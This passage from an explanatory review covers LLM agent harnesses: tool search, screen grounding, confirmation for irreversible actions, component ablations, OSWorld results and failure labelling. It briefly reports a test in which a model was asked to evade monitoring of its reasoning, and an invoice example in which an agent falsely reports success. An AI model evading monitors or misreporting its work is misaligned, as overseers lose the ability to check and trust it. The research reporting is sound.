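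One remedy is tool search, in which the harness gives the model a single search tool and adds a tool's full description to the context only when a search finds it. In an Anthropic setup with more than 50 tools, this reduced the tokens in use at the start from about 77,000 to 8,700. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

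It is less clear that a long list of tools confuses newer models. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation warns that models choose tools significantly less well when they have more than 30 to 50. But when Patel and colleagues increased the list to 128 tools, accuracy with structured calls fell by an average of only 2.3 points, less than one question out of 31. The added tools came from unrelated fields, so a model could easily rule them out, whereas real catalogues contain near-duplicates such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites research in which accuracy falls when a catalogue gains similar tools, which may explain part of the difference between Anthropic's warning and Patel's result.

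Searching can also fail, so keeping tool definitions in files saves space only if the model reliably finds the right ones. In another Anthropic example, an agent that finds tool definitions by browsing files uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000. But in Patel and colleagues' test of a file-based approach, accuracy fell for all 14 models, by 32 points on average, when the number of tools rose from only the relevant ones to 128. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 45.2%.

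### Grounding: from "the Send button" to a point on the screen

A call to `send_email` specifies the operation directly. On a screen, an agent that has decided to click "Next page" must still match that intention to a particular element or point, a step researchers call grounding. If grounding fails, an agent with a perfect plan can still press the wrong button.

A correct decision can easily lead to the wrong operation when the model and the operating system use different coordinates. Suppose the screenshot has two pixels for every unit that the operating system uses to position the mouse. If the model correctly locates a button at (1184, 742) in the screenshot, the harness must convert this to (592, 371) before clicking. Otherwise, the click lands far from the button, and the log shows a correct decision followed by an unexplained failure.

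*Tactile*, published in July 2026, treats this as a problem of the interface between the agent and the software. It examines whether the agent can find a target, operate it and check the result, and whether a developer can later trace what happened. Its tools give the model a list of candidate targets, each with a label, a position, a current state (such as "enabled"), the operations it supports and the source of the information.

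For each target, the system first tries the accessibility data. If a button supports a built-in "press" operation, the system uses that and needs no coordinates. Otherwise it uses character recognition to find visible text and clicks the middle of it. If neither method works, it falls back on the screenshot. After an action that changes something, it observes again and looks for evidence that the action worked, such as a dialog that has closed. It also records when the evidence is weak.

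On Mac desktop tasks, adding these tools to OpenAI's Codex agent raised the success rate from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was 10.0 percentage points for tasks in applications with useful accessibility data and 5.6 points for the rest. The two setups differ in what the agent perceives, how it acts and how it checks the result, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped.

A second test covered four agents on 96 tasks. Codex improved from 38.5% to 50.0%, Claude Code from 33.3% to 43.8%, OpenCode from 33.3% to 40.6%, and Goose from 41.7% to 43.8%. But the higher figures count the best result on each task from three settings, including the baseline without *Tactile*. Since agents' results vary from run to run, taking the best of three baseline runs would probably have raised the baseline score as well.

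### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent that opens the wrong page can go back, but it can't recall an email, and it may not be able to reverse a payment or restore a deleted file. Much of the benefit of a closed loop comes from correcting errors after they happen, which is of little use for these operations, so the agent has to check before it acts. *Tactile* instructs agents to split such operations into locating the control, drafting, verifying and submitting.

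The harness is a natural place for this check because everything the model decides has to pass through it. A rule that no email is sent without the user's approval holds whatever the model writes. MCP's documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. A tool can also pause mid-call to ask the user for confirmation or a missing detail. In the July 2026 version of MCP, the server replies that it needs input, and the client asks the user and repeats the call with the answer. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to have users confirm queries that would delete data.

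To help applications decide when to ask, a tool's author can attach four labels. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains them:

- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing, like listing invoices.
- **Destructive:** it may delete or overwrite something.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the call has no further effect. Setting a filter to "Unpaid" twice is harmless, but sending an email twice is not.
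- **Open-world:** it deals with systems or people outside a closed domain.

None of these labels means "irreversible". Sending an email deletes nothing, so the developer of an email tool could fairly mark it as non-destructive, and an application that asks for approval only before using destructive tools would send the message without asking. By default, the standard treats an unlabeled tool as the riskiest kind, though applications differ in how strictly they follow this. The labels are also only hints, and a developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so a firm guarantee requires a sandbox or network restrictions.

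How precisely a builder can set permissions depends on the form of action. The harness can block `send_email` by name. A command line offers many ways to send a message, so the builder has to restrict which networks and files it can reach. The coordinates of a click at (592, 371) don't identify what the button does, while a click on an element named "Send" at least includes a name the harness can check. Forms of action that let an agent do more therefore tend to be harder to control.

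### Memory, thoughts and messages

Some writers call reasoning and memory updates "internal actions" and distinguish them from external actions, which affect the environment. Arunkumar and colleagues keep reasoning and memory updates separate from the action A. A practical test for an action is whether the model outputs a request that software outside the model then carries out.

By this test, ordinary thinking isn't an action, even though ReAct counts it as one. If the model multiplies two numbers in its written reasoning, that is thought, but if it writes a line of Python and the harness runs it, that is an action, even though nothing in the billing system changes. The distinction matters because the interpreter returns a result that the model didn't write, which can correct the model's mistake. A builder could also define a "think" tool that stores the model's text and returns nothing.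 Using it is technically a tool call, but it does the same job as a thought.

Writing to memory is an action if the model requests it, for example by asking to save a file, but a memory update if the harness automatically copies the model's notes into the next input. Saving a file can have lasting effects. Anthropic describes agents that save working code as functions for later use. If such a function contains a mistake, future runs that use it will repeat the mistake, so a builder may want to apply permissions to the agent's own notes as well.

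Sending a message to another agent is an action for the sender and perception for the recipient. In the simulated company that Mak and colleagues used, the agent could message 17 coworkers, all played by GPT-5, through a chat program. Confirmation that a message arrived doesn't show that anyone will act on it. The researchers first had to fix coworkers that missed messages, stopped too early or worked from outdated information. Starting a subagent can look like an ordinary tool call, with the subagent's report as the result. The subagent is then part of the calling agent's environment, although the person running both may regard them as a single system.

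## Whether the three parts are separate components

A subagent can count as a tool or as an agent, and a file of notes can belong to the brain or to the environment. Perception, brain and action may therefore only be convenient names for stages in a loop. A builder who uses the scheme as a blueprint assumes that the parts perform distinct functions, that each can be built and replaced separately, and that improving one improves the whole agent. The published ways of dividing an agent help to test the first assumption. Testing the other two requires experiments that add, remove or replace parts.

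### Five ways to divide an agent

The scheme of Xi and colleagues had an alternative from the start. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, which a group at Renmin University of China published in August 2023, divides an agent into profile, memory, planning and action. The profile describes the role the agent plays, such as a cautious accountant, and is often a few sentences in the prompt. Perception is not one of the four parts, and memory and planning are separate parts, whereas Xi and colleagues include both in the brain.

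*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023) starts from older computer models of human thought. As Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents in the Large*, CoALA surrounds the language model with memory, a set of actions and a decision-making procedure. It counts reasoning, retrieving memories and updating memory as internal actions. It has no separate perception component, because it treats taking in the environment's response as part of the external action that caused it.

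*Agents in Software Engineering* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reviews 115 papers and divides agents into perception, memory and action. It has no equivalent of the brain in the scheme of Xi and colleagues. Instead, it treats reasoning as an internal action, as CoALA does, and the model's trained parameters as a kind of memory.

Dou and colleagues keep a CoALA-style agent for individual tasks and add a layer above it that keeps running between tasks. Suppose the billing site renames its "Unpaid" filter "Open", and the monthly invoice run starts to fail. An ordinary agent can use its observation of each failure only in the current run. In this design, a persistent perception component connects the failures, and a control component starts a separate task to update the stored procedure. That task tests the new version, checks that it still handles the old cases and keeps the previous version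 as a backup.

| Division | Where reasoning belongs | Where memory belongs | Where perception belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues: perception, brain, action | Brain | Brain | A part of its own |
| 2023 Renmin survey: profile, memory, planning, action | Planning | A part of its own | No separate part |
| CoALA: memory, actions, decision procedure | Internal action | A part of its own | External action |
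| Wang and colleagues: perception, memory, action | Internal action | A part of its own | A part of its own |
| Dou and colleagues: perception and control above a task-level agent | Internal action | Stored context, which actions read and update | Partly in a layer that runs between tasks |

Four of these divisions can describe the same invoice run with no conflict over what happened. At step 3 the model writes down four invoice numbers and concludes that six rows remain. This step is the work of the brain in Xi and colleagues' division, planning in the Renmin group's, and an internal action in CoALA. The run would be the same under every label, so no experiment could show that one of them is right.

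The divisions differ most in how they split the model's stream of text. That stream has no fixed boundaries, so an author can divide it in whatever way suits the purpose. There is less freedom where the agent meets its environment, because separate software with definite inputs and outputs turns a web page into text and executes a click. The claim that the parts have distinct functions is therefore well founded at that boundary but largely a matter of convention inside the brain.

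Dou and colleagues' proposal is more than a change of labels, because it implies that an agent that perceives only during tasks will miss changes between them. A builder could test this by comparing agents with and without the extra layer. The proposal also exposes a gap in the three-part scheme, whose loop begins and ends with a single task.

### Switching perception and memory on and off

Researchers test whether the parts can be separated by switching one off and measuring the change in performance. This is called an ablation. In *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with four games: Tetris, 2048, Sokoban and Candy Crush. In 2048, the player merges numbered tiles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Candy Crush, the player swaps neighbouring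 candies to line up matching ones.

The perception aid gave the model a text list of what was where, such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory aid stored recent positions and moves and prompted the model to reflect on its last move. Thirteen models played with both aids, and ten of them also played without any. The average score of those ten rose in all four games. Six models also played with each aid alone. The results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, show how differently the aids can behave:

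| Game | No aids | Memory only | Perception only | Both | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Tetris | 15.0 | 14.7 | 38.0 | 25.3 | 10.2 |
| 2048 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 | 100.4 |
| Candy Crush | 110.7 | 202.3 | 32.0 | 487.3 | 116.5 |

Sokoban fits the idea of separate components well. The whole gain came from perception, and memory made no difference with or without it.

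In Candy Crush, memory alone raised o4-mini's score by about 92 points and perception alone lowered it by about 79. If the two effects were independent, both aids together would give a score of about 124, but o4-mini scored 487. One possible reason is that an invalid swap leaves the board unchanged, so an agent with an exact description of the board but no memory receives the same input again and may repeat the swap. With memory, it can tell that the swap failed and use the description to choose a better one.

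Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern in the same game. Perception alone raised its score from 177.3 to 386.7, and memory alone lowered it to 93.7. The value of a part therefore depends on the model and on the other parts, so a builder can't measure it in one agent and assume it will be the same in another.

Better perception also didn't help when the model couldn't use it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero in Sokoban in every condition, even when given the exact position of every box. Their weakness was probably in planning the pushes.

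The perception aid took its text directly from the game's data, which removed perception errors, so the experiment estimates how much those errors lower scores. A real perception module, which has to read a page or a picture, would probably bring smaller gains. The results are also noisy, since most models played each game only three times and o1 and o3 only once. With both aids, o4-mini's Candy Crush score had a standard deviation of 198. The paper also gives two scores for GPT-4o in Tetris with both aids, 14.0 and 106.7. The larger one matches its score in the game 2048 and is evidently a copying error.

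### Stripping a harness down

A working harness is more complex than game aids and may contain dozens of tools, instructions and routines that its builders added one by one. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many of these an agent needs. They switched off each module in turn and ran the agent on a set of development tasks. They kept the modules whose removal clearly lowered success and removed the others in batches, testing each smaller version on new tasks.

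One of the harnesses they tested was OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools, the agent answered 29.4% correctly with all 27 modules and 35.0% with only three: web search, a tool for fetching web pages, and delegation, which lets the agent start subagents. With those three also removed, the score fell to 14.4%.

The rise from 29.4% to 35.0% amounts to only ten more correct answers, 63 instead of 53, over three attempts at each of 60 questions. The versions in between scored from 29.4% to 33.9%, with no steady trend. A cautious reading is that the 24 modules contributed nothing measurable on these questions. Removing them also cut the average number of tokens per question by 27%. The drop at the end is much larger, to 26 correct answers. At that point the model was answering almost entirely from what it had learned in training.

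Many of the unnecessary modules supported the brain, including a tool for recording thoughts, a task list, advice on organising the work and a routine for summarising the history. The search and fetch tools, by contrast, supplied facts that the model didn't have.

Advice can even make an agent less efficient. In a shopping test, a different harness included an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives. After filling the cart correctly, the agent made 26 more searches and opened 26 more product pages without changing the cart. Without that instruction, it chose the same products at the same price, made 14 model calls instead of 43, and used 74% fewer tokens.

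PaperQA2, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, shows that treating modules as independent can be misleading. It scored highest, 61.4%, with all 18 modules. With only the three protected modules, it answered none of the questions in 114 attempts and used 5.9 million tokens per question. With no modules, the model answered directly and got 21.9% right.

The tests on single modules gave little sign of this. One module let the agent gather evidence from papers, and another gathered evidence automatically if the agent hadn't. Removing only one of them left accuracy at 38% or 32%, which was normal for these tests. Each could probably make up for the other, but the version that failed completely had neither. That version also lacked the tool for ending a run, so the agent kept working until it ran out of time. When Gao and colleagues removed only that tool, accuracy on the development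 questions reached 80%, far higher than after any other single removal, but the agent used about a million tokens per question.

When two parts can do the same job, a builder who tests parts one at a time can conclude that the agent needs neither, even though it needs at least one. This redundancy makes the agent more robust, but it also makes the agent's reliance on those parts harder to detect.

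All these tests used one model, Qwen3.5-122B, with its reasoning turned off. A stronger model might need even fewer instructions or make better use of the extra tools.

### Adding tools, readable results and memory

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVLHarness*, worked in the other direction, starting with a bare model that answers questions about images and adding parts in a fixed order. They first added raw tools, including object detection, depth measurement and web search. They then added a "capability layer", which gave the model fuller tool descriptions and turned each result into something it could read. For example, the layer converted the raw output of object detection, a code for which pixels belong to each object, into a labelled picture with coordinates. Finally, they added a text memory of earlier results and a multimodal memory, which also let the model reuse earlier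 images.

The table shows average scores for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and the smaller model's scores on general questions about images.

| Version | All tasks, 8B | All tasks, 32B | General questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 37.1 | 41.3 | 58.0 |
| + raw tools | 40.8 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| + capability layer | 44.2 | 48.8 | 56.1 |
| + text memory | 44.9 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
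| + multimodal memory | 47.1 | 52.5 | 59.8 |

On average, every addition helped, which supports the idea that improving a part improves the whole. But on general questions, adding raw tools lowered the smaller model's score by 5.6 points, and the model recovered only after all the later additions. New actions can harm an agent if their results aren't readable, and in this case a better action module was useful only with better perception.

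Each gain in the table comes from adding a part to everything above it, so its size may depend on the order of the additions. Multimodal memory, for example, might have helped less without the capability layer, because the model would have stored results it couldn't read.

The gains carried over to other models, with the complete harness raising average scores across eight models by 9.7 to 12.6 points. GPT-6 Astra went from 60.3 to 70.2. But adding a harness does not necessarily raise a model's score. GPT-6 Luna scored 45.8 alone and 43.8 in OpenAI's Codex, a harness for programming, but 56.5 with OpenVLHarness.

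Gao and colleagues could remove most of a harness without loss. Their results can be reconciled with these if the useful parts are the ones that give a model information or abilities it lacks, such as a web page, an accurate count of small objects or the exact position of a box. Parts that tell the model how to think would be easier to do without, at least when it can already plan for itself. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

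### One model in place of several parts

If a part is useful because the model lacks some ability, better training could make the part unnecessary. This is the argument for the end-to-end agent, in which a single model receives a screenshot and outputs a click with its coordinates. The harness still takes the screenshot, executes the click and keeps the history, but no separate component describes the screen or finds the button.

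The main argument for this design is that it allows joint training. People who build a perception module on its own have to decide what it will report before they know what the planner will need. The accessibility tree of the invoice page, for example, leaves out the red lettering that marks an overdue invoice. When training rewards a single model for finishing tasks, a failure at the end can change how the model interprets the picture at the start. Brooks raised a related objection to robots with a single perception stage.

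The best-known test of computer use is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. People completed 72.36% of them, and the best model at the time completed 12.24%. The benchmark's maintainers later fixed faulty tasks and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified. They distinguish single models from "agentic frameworks", which organise one or more models into a workflow. In these frameworks, one model commonly plans and another finds the targets on the screen.

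Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026. The dates of the entries make it possible to compare the best single models with the best assembled systems over time. The single models in this table worked from screenshots alone.

| Date | Best single model | Best assembled system | Lead of the assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% | 12.1 points |
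| End of October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% | 7.0 points |
| End of April 2026 | Holo3, 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% | −2.1 points |
| 7 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% | 4.2 points |

Single models have nearly caught up with assembled systems, and in April Holo3, which H Company trained specifically to use computers, beat every assembled system on the leaderboard. The assembled systems' 4.2-point lead in August doesn't show that dividing the work is better, because the leading system could also write and run code, which the single models in the table could not. Agent S3 had a different advantage when it scored 69.9%, because it made ten attempts at each task and selected among them. With one attempt, it scored 62.6%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

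Comparing the same model inside and outside a framework is more informative. OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks on its own and 51.0% with Jedi, a small separate model that finds targets on the screen. Adding Jedi therefore more than doubled the success rate without any change to the planner. In Agent S2.5, o3 completed 56.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% alone and 81.5% in the company Pointer's framework, which could also run code.

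The gain from the framework shrank from 33 points to about 9, but the stronger model had less room to improve. Agent S2.5 eliminated about 43% of the failures o3 had on its own, and Pointer's framework eliminated about 34% of Claude's. Good frameworks still helped substantially in 2026, although part of Pointer's gain may come from running code.

Leading models have become better at finding targets, so a planner built on one has much less need for a second model to tell it where to click. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating elements on a screen, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

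### Longer tasks

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is much harder. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The full-completion score counts only tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), updated in September, notes that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in the benchmark developers' own runs. Scores for newer models come from other groups, which tested under varying conditions. The table below uses figures collected by Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results.

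| System | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai (assembled) | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's own run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI's run on the tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own run |
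| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark authors' run |

Claude Fable 5.1's scores aren't comparable with the rest because the tasks and grading were different. Among the others, the assembled system has the highest partial score, but it is only slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 completed more tasks in full. Steel.dev does not record which models worked from screenshots alone, so this comparison is looser than the one on OSWorld-Verified. Neither design has a clear advantage in this comparison, and stronger models have come out since these runs.

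On tasks this long, the agents' main problem is now losing track of constraints and missing information, rather than finding the right button. Memory is also the part that single models have absorbed least, because a run can outgrow any context window. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to do more by itself, but its own harness for the model now includes a new external part, an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows.

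### Specialised groups of neurons

A single model trained for everything may still develop specialisation inside its network. Han, Andreas and colleagues (August 2026) looked for this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks from four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects.

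For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the answers and kept the 0.1% that contributed most. Two tasks from the same area shared an average of 12.9% of these neurons, and two from different areas shared 3.0%.

Overlap alone wouldn't show that the neurons matter, so Han and colleagues also replaced the activity of one task's neurons with the activity from the alternative problem and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks from the same area and 2.5 points on tasks from other areas. Disrupting the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely intact, while disrupting the physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

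This suggests that some division of labour is useful even when nobody designs it, but the parts differ from those in the three-part scheme. The tasks were text problems that the model answered by predicting the next token. The experiment didn't test images, multi-step plans or tool calls, so it found no perception module, planner or action module. The specialisation is partial, since even tasks from the same area mostly relied on different neurons.

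Builders also cannot use these groups of neurons as components. The groups have no defined inputs or outputs, and nobody can take the arithmetic neurons out of one model and install them in another. Evidence of specialised regions in a model therefore supports the claim about distinct functions much more than the claim about replaceable parts.

### Why builders keep separate parts

Cost is one reason to use separate tools. On the 22 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used, GPT-6 Luna alone at its highest reasoning setting scored 48.0 and cost $3.17 per thousand questions. With OpenVLHarness at the medium setting, it scored 56.5 and cost $0.92. A small specialised tool can count objects more cheaply than a large model can by reasoning for longer. These costs cover the model's tokens but not running the tools, so the true difference is smaller.

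A harness can also add cost, as the 24 unnecessary modules in OpenHands did. Separate parts save money when each replaces more expensive work by the model. A builder can test whether they do by removing them one at a time and in combination.

Separate parts are also easier to replace. In OpenVLHarness, the model outputs a request for a type of operation, such as finding an object, and either of two detection programs can carry it out. The builder can switch programs for speed, price or accuracy without changing the request. The harness also works with eight different models as its brain. Making an equivalent change to an end-to-end agent usually requires more training, which could affect its other abilities, and customers of a commercial model may not be able to train it at all.

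The parts still depend on one another even if each can be replaced separately. A new brain may need fewer instructions, interpret results differently or, like o4-mini in Candy Crush, do worse with an aid that helps another model. A builder who can replace a component quickly may therefore still have to test the whole agent again.

The strongest reason to keep the parts separate may be that it makes the agent easier to inspect. If a detection tool returns a labelled picture, a person can check whether it found the right objects before blaming the model's reasoning. A single model that goes straight from pixels to a click leaves nothing to check in between except whatever it writes down. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems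 with fewer written steps, which suggests that an improvement in the model can make the agent harder to check.

Inspection also helps builders choose what to change. Zhou and colleagues had another model, Kimi K3, examine 9,893 failed runs and propose remedies. Its labels matched human judgment in 92 of 100 sampled cases. They then tested two kinds of change on four benchmarks with contrasting diagnoses. On the two where most of the proposed remedies were clearer instructions, rewriting the harness text raised scores by 4.1 and 3.7 points, while building new tools added 0.2 and 0.1. Building tools added 8.2 and 4.5 points on the two where most of the remedies were new tools, and rewriting the text there lowered scores slightly. None of these changes altered the model's parameters.

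## Tracing a failure to one part of the agent

Sorting failed runs helped Zhou and colleagues choose between rewriting their harness's instructions and building new tools. The three-part scheme would make diagnosis even simpler if each failed run had one responsible part, but often a run doesn't. When it does, the builder can work out whether the agent misread its environment, made a bad decision or carried out a good decision badly, and then repair the part responsible. For example, a builder who learned that most failures were misplaced clicks would look for a better way to find targets before switching to a stronger planner.

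### One failed run, three explanations

Suppose the invoice agent works from screenshots. At step 3 the model notes the four invoices over €500 on the first page and decides to click "Next page". The click lands a few pixels to the left of the button, so nothing happens, and the next screenshot shows rows 1–25 again. The model writes that the second page has no new invoices over €500. It then emails finance only four of the six invoices and reports success.

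Three people could read this log and blame three different parts:

- **Action:** the decision was right, but the click missed the button.
- **Perception:** the model took the first page for the second, although the screenshot still showed "1–25 of 31".
- **Brain:** the model assumed that the click had worked, and sent an email it couldn't recall without checking that it had read all 31 rows.

All three descriptions are accurate. Avoiding any one of these errors would probably have let the run succeed, because a model that noticed that the page had not changed could have clicked again.

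### How people and models label failures

To trace a failure in a log like this to one part of the agent, researchers need a list of failure types, someone to apply it and a rule for runs that contain several errors. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear rule. The labeller picks the decisive error, the earliest one the agent never corrects, and trusts the screenshots over the agent's own account of them. By this rule, the invoice run is an action failure.

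The rule sensibly excludes mistakes that the agent repaired, and it doesn't count the later consequences of a mistake as separate causes. But an early mistake becomes decisive only because the agent failed to notice it. In the invoice run, the rule attributes the failure to the click, although any agent that operates a screen will sometimes miss a button and most such misses do no harm.

The definitions of the failure types matter as much as the rule. He and colleagues use five types: visual grounding, finding the way to a function, reasoning and planning, wrong or missing details, and skipped subtasks. In one of their phone tasks, the agent had to unfollow all but three accounts on the social network Mastodon. It tapped "Unfollow", then tapped the same button again after it changed to "Follow", so it kept following and unfollowing the same people. They label this a grounding failure. Someone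 else could reasonably say the agent misread the screen, since each tap landed on the button it was aiming at.

Agreement between labellers varies a lot. In *MobileWeave*, an agent running GPT-6 Astra labelled the failures, and two of the researchers independently labelled 50 of them. The model agreed with one researcher on 94% of those runs and with the other on 96%, while the researchers agreed with each other on 90%.

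*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used six labels, including one for a mixture of planning and grounding, and found much worse agreement between model judges and people. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on 45.1% of 559 failed runs, and a smaller Qwen model on 36.4%. Gemini mostly attributed the failures to planning, while Qwen mostly attributed them to grounding and execution, so a builder's repair list would have depended on which judge they used. Each run had only one human label, so some of the disagreement may come from the human labelers.

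People have to recognise a failure before they can label it. Benchmarks often use a program to check the result, but in everyday use there may be only the agent's report, which in the invoice example claims success. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks. Their typical error was to accept a failed run as a success. On a subset of hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

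### When a remedy for one part harms another

The four failure types in Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, follow the stages of the loop closely:

- **Cognitive failure** belongs to planning. The model misunderstands the goal or the next step, stops too early, or assumes that a failed action succeeded.
- **Visual state misunderstanding** belongs to perception. The model believes, for example, that a menu is open when it is closed.
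- **Hidden operation blindness** concerns the choice of action. The right operation is behind a menu or a keyboard shortcut, and the model doesn't find it. In one run the agent had to create a folder but pressed a shortcut that only shows or hides the bookmarks bar.
- **Grounding error** belongs to execution. The model intends the correct target, but the click misses it.

A Codex-based judge labeled the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on three benchmarks, giving each run every label that applied. The invoice run would get three of the four labels.

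The judge found a cognitive failure in 82.6% of 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a misread screen in 73.1%, a missed hidden operation in 67.1% and a grounding error in 27.5%. These are apparently shares of all tasks, including the successful ones, because the judge's instructions specify that denominator. The agent completed 18.3% of the tasks, so nearly every failed run involved a cognitive failure, and the average failed run had about three labels. The cognitive failure label therefore gives a builder little help in choosing what to repair.

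The same model made a different mix of errors on other benchmarks. On 50 web tasks from the WebForge benchmark, grounding errors were the most common, at 70.0%, and missed hidden operations fell to 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to web pages, which pack many small targets together but usually keep their controls visible. On AgentNetBench, which compares single actions with recorded human ones, misread screens were the most common error, at 45.1%. That figure is a share of actions, so it isn't comparable with the other two, but results from the first two benchmarks alone would suggest different repairs.

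Choi and colleagues then tried to fix this by giving the agent a visual memory of full screenshots from earlier runs that resembled the current situation. They also built a more selective version, AGMem, which stores only the part of the screen that an action changed and retrieves examples that fit the current subtask. If a separate check finds that the run has gone wrong, AGMem blocks the next action and supplies examples of recovery. The table shows the results on OSWorld in percent.

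| | No memory | Full screenshots | AGMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18.3 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6 | 75.0 | 67.1 |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1 | 69.6 | 32.3 |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| Grounding error | 27.5 | 36.1 | 22.5 |

Full screenshots reduced planning and reading errors but increased both kinds of action error. Choi and colleagues think the extra images distracted the model with irrelevant detail. Alternatively, agents with better plans may have got further and so had more chances to misclick. AGMem is evidence against the second explanation, because its agent got further still but made fewer grounding errors.

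Overall, agents still completed slightly more tasks (about seven) with the full screenshots, though their results vary enough between runs that this could be chance. On WebForge, where grounding was the main problem, neither kind of memory raised the success rate above 2%, or one task in 50.

An intermediate version, which used cropped images without AGMem's other features, completed 25.8% of the OSWorld tasks, although the judge still found misread screens in 68.3%. The full system cut that figure to 32.3% but completed only 1.4 percentage points more tasks. Most of the misreadings it eliminated were apparently not what had kept the agent from completing tasks.

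### Seeing or planning: two opposite diagnoses

Two studies from autumn 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about where agents that operate screens go wrong. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan et al., 2026) concludes that errors arise mainly before high-level planning, while the model is working out what is where. Of the wrong answers analysed from web and phone tasks, 78% were grounding errors. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes 90.4% of 63 failed runs to misunderstood intentions or poor planning, and only two runs (3.2%) to errors in locating or operating something on the screen.

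The tasks account for much of this difference. *AgentVQA* has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 of which concern web pages, phones and other interfaces. The model receives a screenshot and chooses one answer. The interface questions come from four sources, and those from two of the sources ask only where to click, so bad planning can hardly cause a failure on them. Many of the wrong options are also deliberately close to the right one, sometimes within a few pixels.

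*ElderBench* collected 249 phone requests from 28 people aged 59 to 84, in their own words. One was "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." An agent has to infer that the person wants the volume raised, but some agents treated such remarks as questions to answer. The agent then works through a live app in up to 25 steps, so it can tap again if it misses a button. A model that picks the wrong coordinates in *AgentVQA* gets no second attempt. A closed loop therefore keeps many grounding errors out of the final count.

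The errors also come from different models. Gupta and colleagues analysed errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that answered 34.5% of the interface questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. The 63 failures in *ElderBench* come from AutoGLM, a small model built to operate phones. Such a model would plausibly tap accurately and still misunderstand an indirect request.

Finally, the labelling rules differ. In *AgentVQA*, Gemini labelled each of its own errors with the single best-fitting type, and the researchers checked 100 labels across all subjects. The paper's grounding category includes confusing the target with a similar element nearby, which Choi and colleagues would count as a misreading or a cognitive failure. Zhan and colleagues read all 63 runs themselves and chose one primary cause for each. Their largest category, with 36 runs, combines misunderstood requests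 with attempts to do something the phone or the agent's permissions didn't allow.

*AgentVQA* better shows how well a model can find a target in one look, and *ElderBench* what goes wrong when people make vague requests of a phone agent. Neither shows whether agents in general fail mainly at seeing or at planning. The results of *OSReward*, which uses human labels on more varied tasks, are closer to those of *ElderBench*. Its annotators, who could assign several labels, found reasoning or planning errors in 86% of the failed runs.

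### Labels describe errors, experiments test remedies

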